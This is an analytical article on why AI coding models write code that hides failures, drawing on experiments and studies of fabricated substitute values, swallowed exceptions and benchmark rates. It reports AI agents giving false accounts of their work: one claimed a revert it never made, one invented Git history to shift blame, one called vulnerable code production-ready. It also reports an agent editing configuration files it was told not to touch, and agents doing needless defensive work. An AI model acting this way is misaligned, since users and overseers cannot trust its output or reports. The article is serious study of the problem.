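# Why code-generating AI models hide failures: the competing explanations and how to test them

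## What it means for generated code to hide a failure

Code-generating AI models are language models that write computer programs from requests in ordinary language. Some complete a few lines in an editor, while coding agents open files, run commands and change whole projects with little supervision. When the code goes wrong, it often crashes or shows an error message. Sometimes, though, the program runs to the end and looks finished while part of the task is missing, faked or broken, and the user finds out days later or never. Engineers commonly call this silent failure, but they disagree about its cause. Proposed causes range from the code that models learn from to the rewards that developers use in training, and each suggests a different fix.

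A table with a missing column is enough to show the behaviour. The Python below uses pandas, a common library for tabular data, to read a file and add 1 to each value in a column called `index_value`.

```python
import pandas as pd

df = pd.read_csv("data.csv")
df["new_column"] = df["index_value"] + 1
```

The file has no such column, so Python stops at the last line with `KeyError: 'index_value'`. This is a visible failure, one the user can see: a crash, a raised error, a failed test or a plain statement that the task is not done. Suppose the user now asks a model to fix it. Unless the column exists under another name, no change to the code can supply the missing numbers, and the request is an impossible task, meaning one with no legitimate solution. The model can respond in several ways.

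```python
# 1. Honest stop in words
# "data.csv has no column 'index_value', so I can't compute new_column."

# 2. A check that raises a clear error
if "index_value" not in df.columns:
    raise ValueError(f"No 'index_value'. Columns: {list(df.columns)}")
df["new_column"] = df["index_value"] + 1

# 3. Swallowed exception
try:
    df["new_column"] = df["index_value"] + 1
except KeyError:
    pass

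# 4. Substitute value
df["new_column"] = df.index + 1
```

A model can stop honestly by saying that it cannot complete the task or by writing a program that raises a clear error at the point of failure. The version with `raise` still fails, but it is more useful than the original because its error message lists the columns that exist, so the user can spot a misspelt name immediately.

The version with `except KeyError: pass` catches the error and discards it without alerting the user or signaling the failure to the rest of the program. The table is left without `new_column`. If a later line reads that column, Python raises a second error there, some distance from the cause. If the program only saves the table, no error message ever appears.

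The substitute value does more damage. Pandas numbers the rows of a freshly loaded table from zero, so `df.index + 1` produces 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the user expected `index_value` to hold a price index starting at 104.2, the first result should be 105.2, but the program gives 1. A test that checks whether `new_column` exists, contains numbers and has no gaps would still pass. To catch the error, a test would have to compare some row with a known correct value.

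A failure is hidden when code or text makes the program appear to work even though it has failed. The word "hide" describes this effect and implies no motive. A model may have in some sense detected the failure, or it may have reproduced a habitual way of writing without detecting anything, and the code can be identical in both cases.

### Twiss's experiment

Jamie Twiss used almost exactly this example to compare older and newer coding models. He is chief executive of Carrington Labs, which builds credit-risk models for lenders, and his team runs AI-written code in a sandbox without human involvement. In *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse* (IEEE Spectrum, January 2026), he argued that coding models had plateaued during 2025 and that the newest had begun to fail more insidiously, by writing code that avoids a crash but does not do the job.

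Twiss sent the missing-column error to nine versions of ChatGPT, mostly variants of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and asked each to fix the error and return completed code without commentary. He ran ten trials per version and sorted the ninety answers into three categories. An answer was helpful if it suggested that the column was probably missing, useless if it did something like restate the question, and counterproductive if it made matters worse, for example by creating fake data to avoid the error.

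GPT-4 gave what Twiss counted as a useful answer all ten times. Three times it explained that the column was probably missing from the data, despite the instruction to return only code. Six times it wrote code that would either throw an error or fill the new column with an error message if the column was missing. Once it returned the original code. GPT-4.1 did arguably better. In nine of ten trials it printed the list of columns and added a code comment for the user to check whether the column was there. GPT-5 used the substitute value, `df.index + 1`, every time. Twiss then repeated the exercise on Anthropic's Claude models and reported the same trend, but gave no counts. The older models more or less gave up on the problem, and the newer ones sometimes dealt with it and sometimes hid it.

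The contrast between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is too wide to be luck. If both models gave counterproductive answers at the same underlying rate, ten such answers among twenty would all come from one model about once in 92,000 comparisons. The rate is far less certain. Ten out of ten gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 100%, since a model that used the substitute only 69% of the time would still produce it in ten straight trials about one time in forty. All ten trials also repeat one prompt, so the interval applies only to that prompt, and not to a missing file, a failed network call, or even a missing column with a different name.

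The column name `index_value` may have affected the result. In pandas, a table's row labels are called its index, and a programmer could easily write `index_value` when they meant the value of the index. If so, GPT-5 made a reasonable guess about what the programmer meant. It should still have told the user about the guess, and a one-line comment would have been enough. A column called `credit_score` would have been a better test because the name doesn't suggest the index.

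The instruction to return code without commentary is a bigger problem, because it forbids the most natural honest response, which is to stop and tell the user what is wrong. Three of GPT-4's ten successes violated this instruction, and a model that follows instructions more faithfully would lose those three even if it were no more inclined to cover up an error. This can explain only part of the difference. GPT-4.1 followed the instruction and still pointed the user to the missing column in a code comment, and GPT-5 could have done the same or raised an error.

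Twiss also sorted the answers himself, and some of his decisions are open to dispute. He counted the GPT-4 answer that merely restated the original code among the ten useful ones, although it fits his own definition of "useless". Some of the six answers with error handling are doubtful too. A program that writes "column not found" into every cell keeps running and passes text to later steps that expect numbers, and a person will notice only if they look at the table. The article does not report how many of the six did this, so GPT-4's count of honest stops in the strict sense is between three and nine.

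Finally, the models are old for this field. Epoch AI's table of frontier models dates GPT-5 to August 2025, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro by that December and GPT-5.5 Pro by April 2026. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead in version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Twiss's result is good evidence that a more capable model can hide a failure that an older one reported, but it is weak evidence of how often current models do so.

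### Kinds of hidden failure

Using a substitute value is one of several ways code can hide a failure. The table groups the common ones by what hides the failure and shows how each would look in the missing-column example.

| Kind | What covers the failure | In the missing-column example |
|---|---|---|
| Swallowed exception | Code that catches an error and discards it | `except KeyError: pass` |
| Invented default | A fixed stand-in for a value that should exist | `df.get("index_value", 0) + 1`, which puts 1 in every row |
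| Fabricated data | Made-up values that look like real ones | Random numbers around 100 in place of `index_value` |
| Stub presented as finished | A function with the right name and no working body | `add_index(df)`, which returns the table unchanged |
| Omitted requirement | A working program that skips part of the request | A script that cleans and saves the table and never computes `new_column` |
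| False report of completion | A statement about work that did not happen | "Added new_column and checked the values", with no such check |

GPT-5's row numbers most resemble fabricated data, because they vary from row to row, have the right type and are unrelated to what the user asked for. The kinds can also occur together, as when an agent writes a stub and then reports the feature as complete.

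*AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-generated code, gives a similar list: silent exception handling, broad try/catch blocks (code that catches every type of error), "optimistic" return values, degraded service without disclosure, and tests that cover only the case where everything goes well. The last item is a useful addition because a narrow test suite can hide a failure just as an `except` clause can. The framework also attributes a motive to each form, for instance that raising an error "feels like giving up". These motives are conjectures about cause, and the list is just as usable without them. *AIRA* also asserts that human developers do not produce such code at the same rate or in the same form, a claim that should be tested by counting cases in human and AI-generated code.

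Some kinds of hidden failure are easier to count than others. An automatic scan can find `except: pass` or a suspicious default in a million files because the pattern is in the text. To find omitted requirements and most fabricated data, someone has to compare the program with the request. Counts that rely on pattern matching will therefore cover the first two rows of the table best.

False reports leave the least trace in the code because they occur in what the agent tells the user. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a taxonomy of safety failures by coding agents, describes several. One agent repeatedly claimed to have reverted an unauthorised configuration change when it had reverted nothing. Another caused a crash in parsing a data file, then invented a history of changes in Git, the standard system for tracking edits to code, that put the blame elsewhere. A third presented code as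 ready for production although it had introduced 16 high-severity SQL injection vulnerabilities, which can let an attacker send commands to a database. The taxonomy also includes failures that were not hidden. In one serious breach of instructions, an agent told not to modify any existing code changed core configuration files, and the system visibly failed to boot.

Some fallbacks hide nothing. If the user asked for zero wherever a value is missing, zero is correct. A shop that shows yesterday's price and labels it as yesterday's has degraded its service but has disclosed it. Cases that involve logging are harder to judge. Generated code often catches an error, writes a warning to a log file and returns 0. An engineer who reads the log can learn of the failure, but the failure is hidden from the program that receives the 0, which cannot distinguish that 0 from a real zero, and from most users,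 who never open the log. Because a failure can be hidden from one party and visible to another, it makes sense to judge by the person or program that will act on the result.

### Hidden failures and ordinary bugs

If a model writes `+ 10` where the user asked for `+ 1`, the program runs and produces the wrong output without an error message. The user is no better off than with a hidden failure, but this is an ordinary mistake, with a different mechanism and remedy.

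A rough test is to remove whatever covers the failure and see whether the failure becomes visible. Deleting the `try` and `except` lines from the swallowed exception brings back the `KeyError`. Replacing `df.index` with the column that the user named makes Python stop again. The `+ 10` mistake never produced a signal that could be suppressed, so there is nothing to remove, and only someone who knows the right answer can find it. Stubs and omitted requirements pass the test more loosely, because the gap is plain without the function name, tidy output or sentence such as "all done" that covers it.

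By this test, the vulnerabilities in the SQL injection case could be ordinary bugs of the kind human programmers introduce without noticing. But the statement that the code was ready for production is a false report if the agent had done nothing to establish it.

A failure can be hidden from one observer and visible to another. In Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an engineer at the security company describes a crash in Vendetect, a tool for analysing Git repositories. The developer who hit the crash turned to Claude, which blamed a complex recursive function (a function that calls itself) and submitted a bug report and an extensive fix. The engineer had written the function months earlier and found the explanation plausible. The fix stopped the crash, but the program's output was now empty and the unit tests, small automatic checks of individual functions, were failing.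 The fix had turned a visible failure into one that was hidden from anyone who looked only for the crash, though still visible to anyone who ran the tests. Whether Claude's change suppressed an error or simply contained a new mistake, catching it required checking what the program produced as well as whether it ran.

### Three senses of "confident"

Users often complain that a model was confidently wrong, and "confidently" can mean at least three things. The simplest is a confident tone, as in "Fixed, your script now works" rather than "this may not be what you want." Tone belongs to the prose around the code, so developers can train a model to sound more modest without changing the code it writes.

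A second sense is token probability. A language model writes text in short pieces called tokens. At each step, it assigns every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens: p(first token) × p(second, given the first) × p(third, given the first two) × .... This product measures how likely the model is to write that answer after that prompt, not how likely the code is to be right, so a very common but wrong idiom can have a higher probability than a correct but unusual line.

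Twiss's trials roughly estimate this second quantity. If GPT-5 substitutes the row number in ten of ten samples, then answers of that kind have most of the probability under that prompt and those settings. The interval estimate for their share is 69% to 100%.

The third sense is the probability a model states when someone asks how likely its code is to do what the user wanted. Confidence calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it rates at 90% are correct. Twiss did not ask for a probability, and his ban on commentary left no room for one or for much of a tone. GPT-5 might have estimated a 20% chance that `df.index + 1` was what he wanted and still returned it. Even a well-calibrated model can hide a failure when the request leaves no place to mention its confidence.

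### How developers make a code model

The competing explanations place the cause at different stages of a model's development. In pretraining, a developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and code, and adjusts it after each batch to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given the first lines of a script, it produces the kind of lines that usually follow in such scripts, including swallowed exceptions.

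Everything after that is post-training, which usually has several parts that developers mix and repeat in different ways. In one part, the developer collects examples of good responses, from people or other models, and trains the model to imitate them. In another, raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the usual form, the reward model gives each answer a score, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). If A scores one point higher than B, that chance is 73%. The developer then trains the code model to write answers that score well. If the raters do not run the code, the scores reflect how the answer looks to them.

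Developers can also use test-based reward, where they run the generated program against automatic tests and reward the model when the program passes. No rater has to read the code, so this scales to millions of attempts. The behavior it rewards depends entirely on what the tests check.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in all of these stages, and OpenAI has published little about the details, so Twiss's comparison cannot show which of them made the difference. There are five competing explanations. The first is that public code is full of broad exception handlers, placeholder values and unfinished functions, and models trained on it write more of the same. The second is that models generate code one token at a time, and a model that has begun a solution tends to continue with whatever plausibly comes next, which is rarely to stop halfway. The third is that the model lacks context, such as the data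 file, the rest of the project or the user's purpose, and fills the gap with a guess. The fourth is that benchmarks typically give credit for a solved task and none for stopping and reporting a problem, which favours models that always return something. The fifth is that training rewards code that appears to work, either because a hidden failure can pass the tests or because the people approving the code did not look closely. Twiss's own guess, that models learned from users who accepted code because it ran, is a version of the fifth explanation.

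## How often AI-written code hides failures

*AIRA*, which William Parris published in April 2026, counts signs of hidden failure in AI-written and human-written code. Parris wanted to measure what he calls failure truthfulness, which a system has when its "observable outputs accurately represent its internal success or failure state". A program can work perfectly in normal use and still lack it. In Parris's example, a function saves a record and returns the status "ok". If the save raises an exception, the function logs a warning and returns "ok" anyway. Nobody would notice the fault until a save failed, and ordinary tests seldom make one fail.

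### AI-written and human-written files compared

The *AIRA* scanner reads source code without running it. It has 15 checks, 13 of them automatic, and grades each finding as high severity (the code clearly conceals a failure), medium (risky ambiguity) or low (a fallback that may be acceptable in context).

For his main comparison, Parris took 955 files from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that coding agents submitted on GitHub. He matched them by programming language and file size with 955 files from GitHub pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The AI files had 415 high-severity findings, and the human files had 231.

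| Language | Files per group | High-severity findings per AI file | Per human file | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 327 | 0.682 | 0.367 | 1.86 |
| Python | 311 | 0.293 | 0.129 | 2.27 |
| TypeScript | 317 | 0.319 | 0.224 | 1.42 |
| All | 955 | 0.435 | 0.242 | 1.80 |

Parris also gives results for six of the individual checks, and there the difference is much less uniform.

| Check | Severity | AI | Human |
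|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions swallowed or neutralised | Varies | 263 | 185 |
| Safety relaxed outside production | High | 23 | 13 |
| Background tasks without supervision | Medium | 80 | 96 |
| Degraded output with no sign of lower confidence | Medium | 43 | 45 |
| Scattered fallbacks | Low | 33 | 35 |
| Return values that blur "absent" and "failed" | Medium | 30 | 32 |

These numbers appear to count files, since they are too small to be counts of findings. If so, the scanner found suppressed exceptions in 27.5% of AI files and 19.4% of human files. That is a real gap, but the fault was common in human files too. The two groups were nearly level on fallbacks, return values and confidence, and the human files did worse on background tasks.

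The severity grades make the headline ratio look more general than it is. In an earlier scan of six company systems, 11 of the 13 automatic checks each produced findings of only one grade. The four checks on which AI files did no worse than human files are all graded medium or low, so they don't affect the comparison of 0.435 with 0.242. Across all grades, the AI files have 1,196 findings and the human files have 914, a ratio of 1.31.

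Besides the six in the table, the checks also cover success reported after a critical failure, lost audit records, switches that bypass safeguards, start-up code that continues after an error, random settings in decision code, repeated writes that may take effect twice, and too little testing of failure paths. Two more, for duplicated logic that becomes inconsistent and outputs with no traceable source, need a human reviewer. Parris gives no separate results for these checks in the main comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the high-severity excess comes from exception handling alone.

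### How much weight the comparison can bear

*AIRA* gives no confidence interval or significance test for the main result. If the findings were all independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of 1.80 would run from about 1.5 to 2.1. But one file can produce twenty findings, and files in the same project are written in similar ways. The AI files come from only 135 repositories, compared with 279 for the human files, so the real interval is wider.

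Parris's earlier pilot compared 300 AI files with 300 human files. The AI files averaged 0.267 high-severity findings each and the human files 0.203. Even if we treat the findings as independent, that ratio of about 1.3 is compatible with no difference, and the human files had more findings overall, 279 to 252. The high-severity gap was large in JavaScript (0.54 against 0.17) but absent in Python (0.11 against 0.12). In TypeScript, the human files looked worse until Parris set aside one file that held 22 of their 32 high-severity findings.

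The Python gap opened between the two studies because the AI rate rose from 0.11 to 0.29, although both AI samples came from AIDev. The human rate in Python barely changed, from 0.12 to 0.13, even though Parris rebuilt the control group from scratch for the main study and improved it. Drawing a different set of AI files thus changed the Python result by a larger factor than the AI-human difference that the study reports.

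The labels are also imperfect, but these errors should mostly narrow the gap because they make the groups more alike. An agent may have edited a few lines in a file that people wrote, and a human control may contain code that someone pasted from a chatbot without saying so. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, dealt with the first problem by running analysis tools on each file before and after a commit (a saved change) and counting only new issues on the changed lines. Across 302,600 commits credited to AI tools, 7.5% to 14.8% introduced at least one issue of any kind, depending on the assistant. A similar study with matched human commits would be a stronger test than comparing whole files.

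Differences between projects could bias the result in either direction. Parris matched language and size but not what the software does. A file that calls three web services has more exceptions to handle than one that sorts a list. If people use agents more for the first kind of work, AI files will contain more suppressed exceptions even if agents and people handle each error equally well.

Parris built the scanner after seeing AI-written code fail quietly in the company systems he later scanned, and he chose its checks to catch that behaviour. If people tend to hide failures in other ways, the scanner would miss them. Parris says that the severity grades are heuristic and that some flagged code is reasonable in context. He doesn't report a hand-checked sample, which would show how many findings concealed a real failure.

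The choice of tool can even change whether AI-written or human code looks worse. In *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a comparison of C++ programs, sanitizers (tools that monitor a running program for errors such as invalid memory access) caught faults in 9.3% of the AI-written programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human ones. Clang-tidy, which analyzes code without running it, flagged 59.2% of the human programs and 27.7% to 33.6% of the AI-written ones, depending on the model. Neither tool is designed specifically to detect hidden failures, but *AIRA* would be more convincing if a second scanner, built by someone with no stake in the hypothesis, produced the same result. No one seems to have independently repeated its comparison yet.

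The exception-handling result is moderate evidence of a real difference because it appeared in both studies and, in the main study, four of the other five checks in the table showed no excess in AI files. The 1.80 ratio is much less certain.

### Error handling in agents' pull requests

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by AI agents from the same AIDev dataset. Only 49.6% included any change to tests. Error-handling constructs such as `try` and `catch` blocks were the most consistently under-tested, with miss rates as high as 86.0% in Java and 81.0% in Python. A handler that returns "ok" after a failed save can therefore enter a project without any test having run it.

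Logs are sometimes the only trace of a suppressed error. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,550 agent pull requests in 81 repositories. Agents changed logging less often than people did in 58.4% of the repositories, but wrote denser logging when they did change it. They also did not comply with 67% of constructive requests about logging, so asking for better logs may not be enough.

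### Hidden failures in finished applications

Columbia University's DAPLab studied what users of AI-written programs see, which scans of source files cannot show. The team built more than 15 applications with Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit by "vibe coding", in which the user describes what the program should do and does not read the code. In tests up to November 2025, it recorded hundreds of failures and sorted them into nine patterns. One of its three main findings was that agents repeatedly suppressed errors they should have reported to the user.

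Two of its examples come from a journal app with a button that generates a summary of the day's entry. In one, the request failed and the code logged the error to the browser's developer console, while the user saw a "Generating…" message that never went away. In the other, the agent had used a placeholder access key without asking for a real one. The request failed, and the app displayed a fixed sentence beginning "Today was a good day" as if it were the summary. The second failure is worse because a user could easily believe the summary was real.

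DAPLab's study is good evidence that error suppression occurs across popular tools, but it does not report how many of the failures it found involved suppressed errors, or how often each tool suppressed them. Its table records only whether a pattern appeared in a tool, and two of the five tools ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. No one built the same applications by hand for comparison. Several of the nine patterns are ordinary bugs, such as a discount applied to individual items when it should apply to the whole basket. The study's broader claim that traditional bugs are visible and vibe-coding bugs are silent is too strong, since the team's own records include crashes.

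### Visible errors are still common

A model that had simply learned to avoid visible failure should rarely write code that doesn't compile. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (*Unreliable in Practice?*, August 2026) collected 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. Seven models had written them in C, C++, Java and Rust to solve programming-contest problems. Many of the mistakes were elementary. Missing imports, where a program uses a library without loading it, made up 56.6% of compilation errors in C++ and 35.5% in C.

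The study tested old models, though, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The most recent, gpt-oss:120b, made one missing-import error in C++, while Qwen2.5 14B made 1,331. The study also left out programs that ran but gave wrong answers, so it cannot show what share of failures were visible. It does, however, rule out the idea that language models in general avoid visible errors.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that the programming language can determine whether a fault is visible. Numeric overflow, where a result is too large for its data type, accounted for 44% of runtime errors in Rust but only about 4% to 5% in the other three languages. In debug mode, a Rust program stops when overflow occurs, while programs in the other languages usually continue with a wrong number. A model could therefore make overflow mistakes equally often in Rust and C but appear far more prone to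 silent failure in C.

Feedback can have a similar effect. When the researchers returned crashing programs to the models with the error, the models corrected fewer than one in ten for any common type of runtime error. Between a fifth and a third ran but produced wrong output. In those cases, the models had removed the crash without solving the problem. A user would see the same result whether the model hid the failure or tried to repair the program and failed.

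Few studies count both visible and hidden failures. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) comes close for one narrow task, writing unit tests. Of 14,320 generated tests, 10.0% failed to compile, 9.7% failed when run and 7.5% were placeholders. Some of the placeholders came from a test-writing tool whose generation step had failed, so the 7.5% partly reflects the tool as well as the models.

Records of rejected work are less useful for measuring how often AI-written code hides failures. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), 17% of 600 rejected agent pull requests had failed automated builds or tests, and only 2% were incomplete implementations. But a reviewer who misses a hidden failure may well accept the change, which keeps it out of a sample of rejections.

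### Measurements on current models

The best recent figures come from trading software. In *MintEval*, Wang, Wang and He (2026) asked models to write a program from a trader's instructions in everyday language. They ran each program and a reference version on the same bitcoin prices and compared the two programs' positions in every 15-minute interval. They counted a program as a silent failure if it ran without an error but disagreed with the reference in more than 10% of the intervals in which either was active.

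The table shows results for five models on the same 200 tasks. The last column is the share of all failures that were silent.

| Model | Error or timeout | Silent failure | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 67.0% | 33.0% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 36.5% | 61.5% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.5% | 82.0% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5% | 71.0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 27.5% | 100% |

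Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, had the lowest rate of silent failure, but all of its failures were silent. It failed on 55 of 200 tasks, a rate of 27.5% (95% interval about 22% to 34%). Another 15% of its programs differed from the reference by less than the threshold. Wang and colleagues point out that Opus 5.5 helped write the reference library and the task conventions, which may have favoured it.

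Most of the silent failures they describe are ordinary bugs. One program was supposed to set its stop, the price at which it sells to limit a loss, relative to its purchase price. Instead, it moved the stop in every interval to follow the latest price. Bugs like this don't suppress an error, so the 27.5% is a rate of silent wrong behaviour and is weak evidence of how often Opus 5.5 covers up a failure.

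Two other benchmarks give less direct figures. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, up to GPT-5.2, on writing whole applications, and found that 82.8% of failures came after the program could run. Those failures include exceptions and timeouts, which a user can see, so the silent share must be lower. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that 16.5% of agents' attempts to repair code in security tasks (170 of 1,030) ended in a confirmed silent failure.

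Asking another model to read the code may not help. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the instructions and the finished programs, and it approved all 55 of Opus 5.5's silent failures and all 120 of GPT-5.4-mini's that it judged. It did reject all seven programs written for a different strategy, so it could recognise when a program did the wrong task, but it missed the faults in programs that attempted the right one.

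*AIRA* reports something similar, with a language model finding one problem for every 44 that the scanner found. This result is exploratory. The prompts for whole repositories were too long and the system cut them short, so the model never received some of the code. On three files that it received in full, the model reported 6 findings and the scanner reported 89, but nobody established which was right. The trading benchmark is better evidence because running the programs had already shown which ones were wrong.

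### Why a difference in frequency does not identify a cause

The trading results show how the silent share of failures can rise without any tendency to hide them. The strongest model failed silently slightly less often than the weakest, but silent failures made up 100% of its failures, compared with 33% of the weakest model's. A more capable model can more easily eliminate compiler errors and crashes because they are easy to detect, so the mistakes that remain are the ones that produce no signal. Someone who looked only at failed programs might mistake the increase for evidence that developers had trained the stronger model to conceal its errors.

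A higher count of swallowed exceptions is also ambiguous. If agents write twice as many exception handlers as people do, they will swallow more exceptions per file even when each handler is no worse. Some of the extra handlers may be misplaced caution. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, found that developers would accept 38% of runs containing such work without changes, compared with 78% of runs without it. To tell whether agents write worse handlers or just more of them, a study would have to measure the share of handlers that conceal an error, as well as the number per file.

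Even a clean difference per handler would not rule out any of the five explanations, because any of the proposed influences could lead a model to write `except: pass`. Parris attributes the excess to training on human approval, but the files in *AIRA* come from finished products in which all of these influences were present. He does not compare models that differ only in how developers rewarded them.

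## The case for the training data

If programmers often discard errors, leave functions unfinished and demonstrate their code only on convenient data, a base model that learns from their files will do the same, even if no developer rewards it for hiding a failure. This explanation assumes very little, and part of it is easy to check because researchers counted bad error handling in human code long before coding agents existed.

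### Error handling in human code

Kery, Le Goues and Myers (2016), in *Examining Programmer Practices for Locally Handling Exceptions*, sorted 12.25 million `catch` blocks, Java's equivalent of Python's `except`, from projects on GitHub. Of these, 12.4% were empty. Another 10% only printed the stack trace (the list of calls that led to the error), at least 10% only wrote to a log, and 5% only returned a value. These add up to about 37%, or slightly less if some handlers were counted as both printing and logging. Plain `Exception`, which covers almost any error, made up 26% of the exceptions caught. They also read 50 of these catch-all handlers, which were most commonly used around calls to a web server or database.

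Some of this code came from editor templates. Eclipse, a popular Java editor, filled new `catch` blocks with a line that prints the stack trace and a "TODO" comment, and Kery and colleagues suspect that many people left them unchanged. A model learns such a template as readily as code that a programmer chose deliberately.

The worst habit, leaving exception handlers empty, is also common in popular projects. *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns* (De Pádua and Shang, 2017) analysed 16 well-known Java and C# projects. The share of empty handlers ranged from 2.6% in one part of Hadoop to 31% in the core of Eclipse's own Java tools, and was 11.5% of the 11,797 handlers across all the projects. Handlers that only displayed or logged something made up 9.6%, about half the rate on GitHub at large. Training a model only on popular repositories would therefore remove some of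 the bad examples but hardly any of the empty handlers.

Choosing code by experienced programmers might not help either. *How Developers Use Exception Handling in Java?* (Asaduzzaman, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues) looked at 274,000 Java projects and found that catch-all handlers were the most frequent bad practice, followed by ignored exceptions. The most experienced group did worst on most of the bad practices, although the study measured experience by number of commits, which is closer to productivity than to skill.

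Later work by de Pádua and Shang, summarised in It Will Never Work in Theory's *exception handling practices and post release defects* (2021), found that catch-all handlers and handlers that only log were strongly associated with defects after release. But *Challenging Analytical Knowledge On Exception-Handling*, a study of 32 Java applications, found very good uses for both empty and catch-all handlers. For example, a program that deletes a temporary file can safely ignore the error it gets if the file is already gone. So a model needs to learn when an empty handler is safe, and the handler's text alone rarely contains that information.

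### The rate a faithful imitator would reach

A model that reproduced the GitHub habits exactly would leave about one error handler in eight empty. Up to 37% of its handlers would hide the error from the rest of the program, though more than half of those would write something to a log or the console. If handlers were independent, 48% of programs with five handlers would contain at least one empty one. Programmers tend to handle errors the same way throughout a file, so the true share is lower, with the empty handlers concentrated in fewer programs.

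A model that imitated its training data would also report many errors honestly. In 38% of the `try` blocks that Kery and colleagues examined, the programmer let the exception pass to the caller or threw another one in its place. GPT-5 produced a substitute in all ten trials, which doesn't look like a sample from this mixture. A model that did so 37% of the time would produce ten out of ten about once in 21,000 sets of ten trials.

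That comparison is loose, partly because a missing column is a different situation from a caught exception, and partly because products often don't sample in proportion to the model's probabilities. A low temperature setting makes likely text even more likely, and stock phrases gain the most. There is essentially one way to write an empty handler, while useful handlers differ from program to program, so the empty one can be the most likely text even where most programmers would have done something better.

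The programming language matters too. Java's compiler makes programmers either handle certain exceptions or declare them, which tempts people to write a handler just to get the code to compile. Python has no such rule. *Exception Miner* (Souza, Alves and colleagues) counted 4,859 bad exception-handling patterns in Java code and 924 in Python across 11 mixed-language projects, but it doesn't report how many handlers each language had, so we can't calculate rates. The human-written half of the *AIRA* comparison is a better guide for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. The scanner apparently found suppressed exceptions in 19.4% of those files.

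### Tutorials, stubs and missing refusals

A tutorial author knows that the example's file exists and contains the right column, so the code doesn't handle failure. Tutorials are hard to count, but test suites show a similar imbalance. *How Java Programmers Test Exceptional Behavior* found that only 13% of the tests in 1,157 projects deal with exceptions. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) ran the test suites of 25 Python systems and found that 21.4% of the methods that ran ever raised an exception. In the median method of that group, only one call in ten raised one. A model therefore has many more examples of code working than of code failing properly.

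This does not by itself explain hidden failures, because a script with no error handling crashes when the column is missing. Tutorials are more likely to teach a model to fabricate data. They often define a small table of plausible, invented numbers so that readers can run the example. That is good practice in a tutorial, but a model that does the same for a real request has replaced the user's data with made-up numbers.

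Stubs and test files pose a similar problem. Programmers write functions that return `True` until someone finishes them, and tests often use fake objects in place of a real database. Kery and colleagues left out another 4 million exception handlers because they were in test classes, where ignoring an exception is acceptable. A model that trains on these files has to learn which habits belong only in tests and prototypes. Mature projects contain few obvious stubs. De Pádua and Shang found only 12 handlers, about 0.1% of the total, that contained only a "TODO" or "FIXME" comment. The argument about stubs therefore depends on the prototypes, homework and abandoned projects that GitHub also holds.

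Refusals may be the largest gap in the training data. Repositories preserve finished work. When a client asks for a calculation on a column that doesn't exist, a sensible programmer emails the client about it and commits nothing, so the exchange stays private. Forums do contain answers explaining that something is impossible, but a request, a failed attempt and a clear refusal seldom appear together in one file. This gap explains why models rarely say they couldn't do a task better than it explains why their code rarely raises an error, because human code is full of `raise` and `throw`.

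### Errors from error-free data

Cleaning the data would not remove every error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a base model can make mistakes even if every statement in its training data is true. Their argument compares writing an answer with a simpler task, judging whether a given answer is valid. Take a collection in which half the answers are valid and half are errors, and classify an answer as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model's probabilities separate the two groups badly, the model must also produce errors when it writes:

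error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

Here V is the largest number of valid answers to any question, E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers, and δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the probability the model gives its high-probability answers and their probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if the model gave these answers too much probability overall, scaling that probability down would improve its predictions, and training would push it in that direction.

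The result is most concrete for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where no pattern lets anyone work out the answer. Let N be the number of training examples and s the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the data answers exactly once, divided by N. Then, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The share of these facts that the model gets wrong is at least about as large as the share it saw only once. The reason comes from an estimator by Alan Turing. If 20% of the items in a sample appear only once, roughly 20% of future draws will be items that weren't in the sample. The model has learned that people answer questions about birthdays, but it has no date to give for people whose birthdays weren't in its training data.

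With s at 20%, 364 possible wrong dates per person, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 90%, so the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The theorem allows a model to avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", but such a model is a poor match for text in which people usually do answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that such errors are inevitable only for base models, and that they persist after post-training because of how benchmarks are scored.

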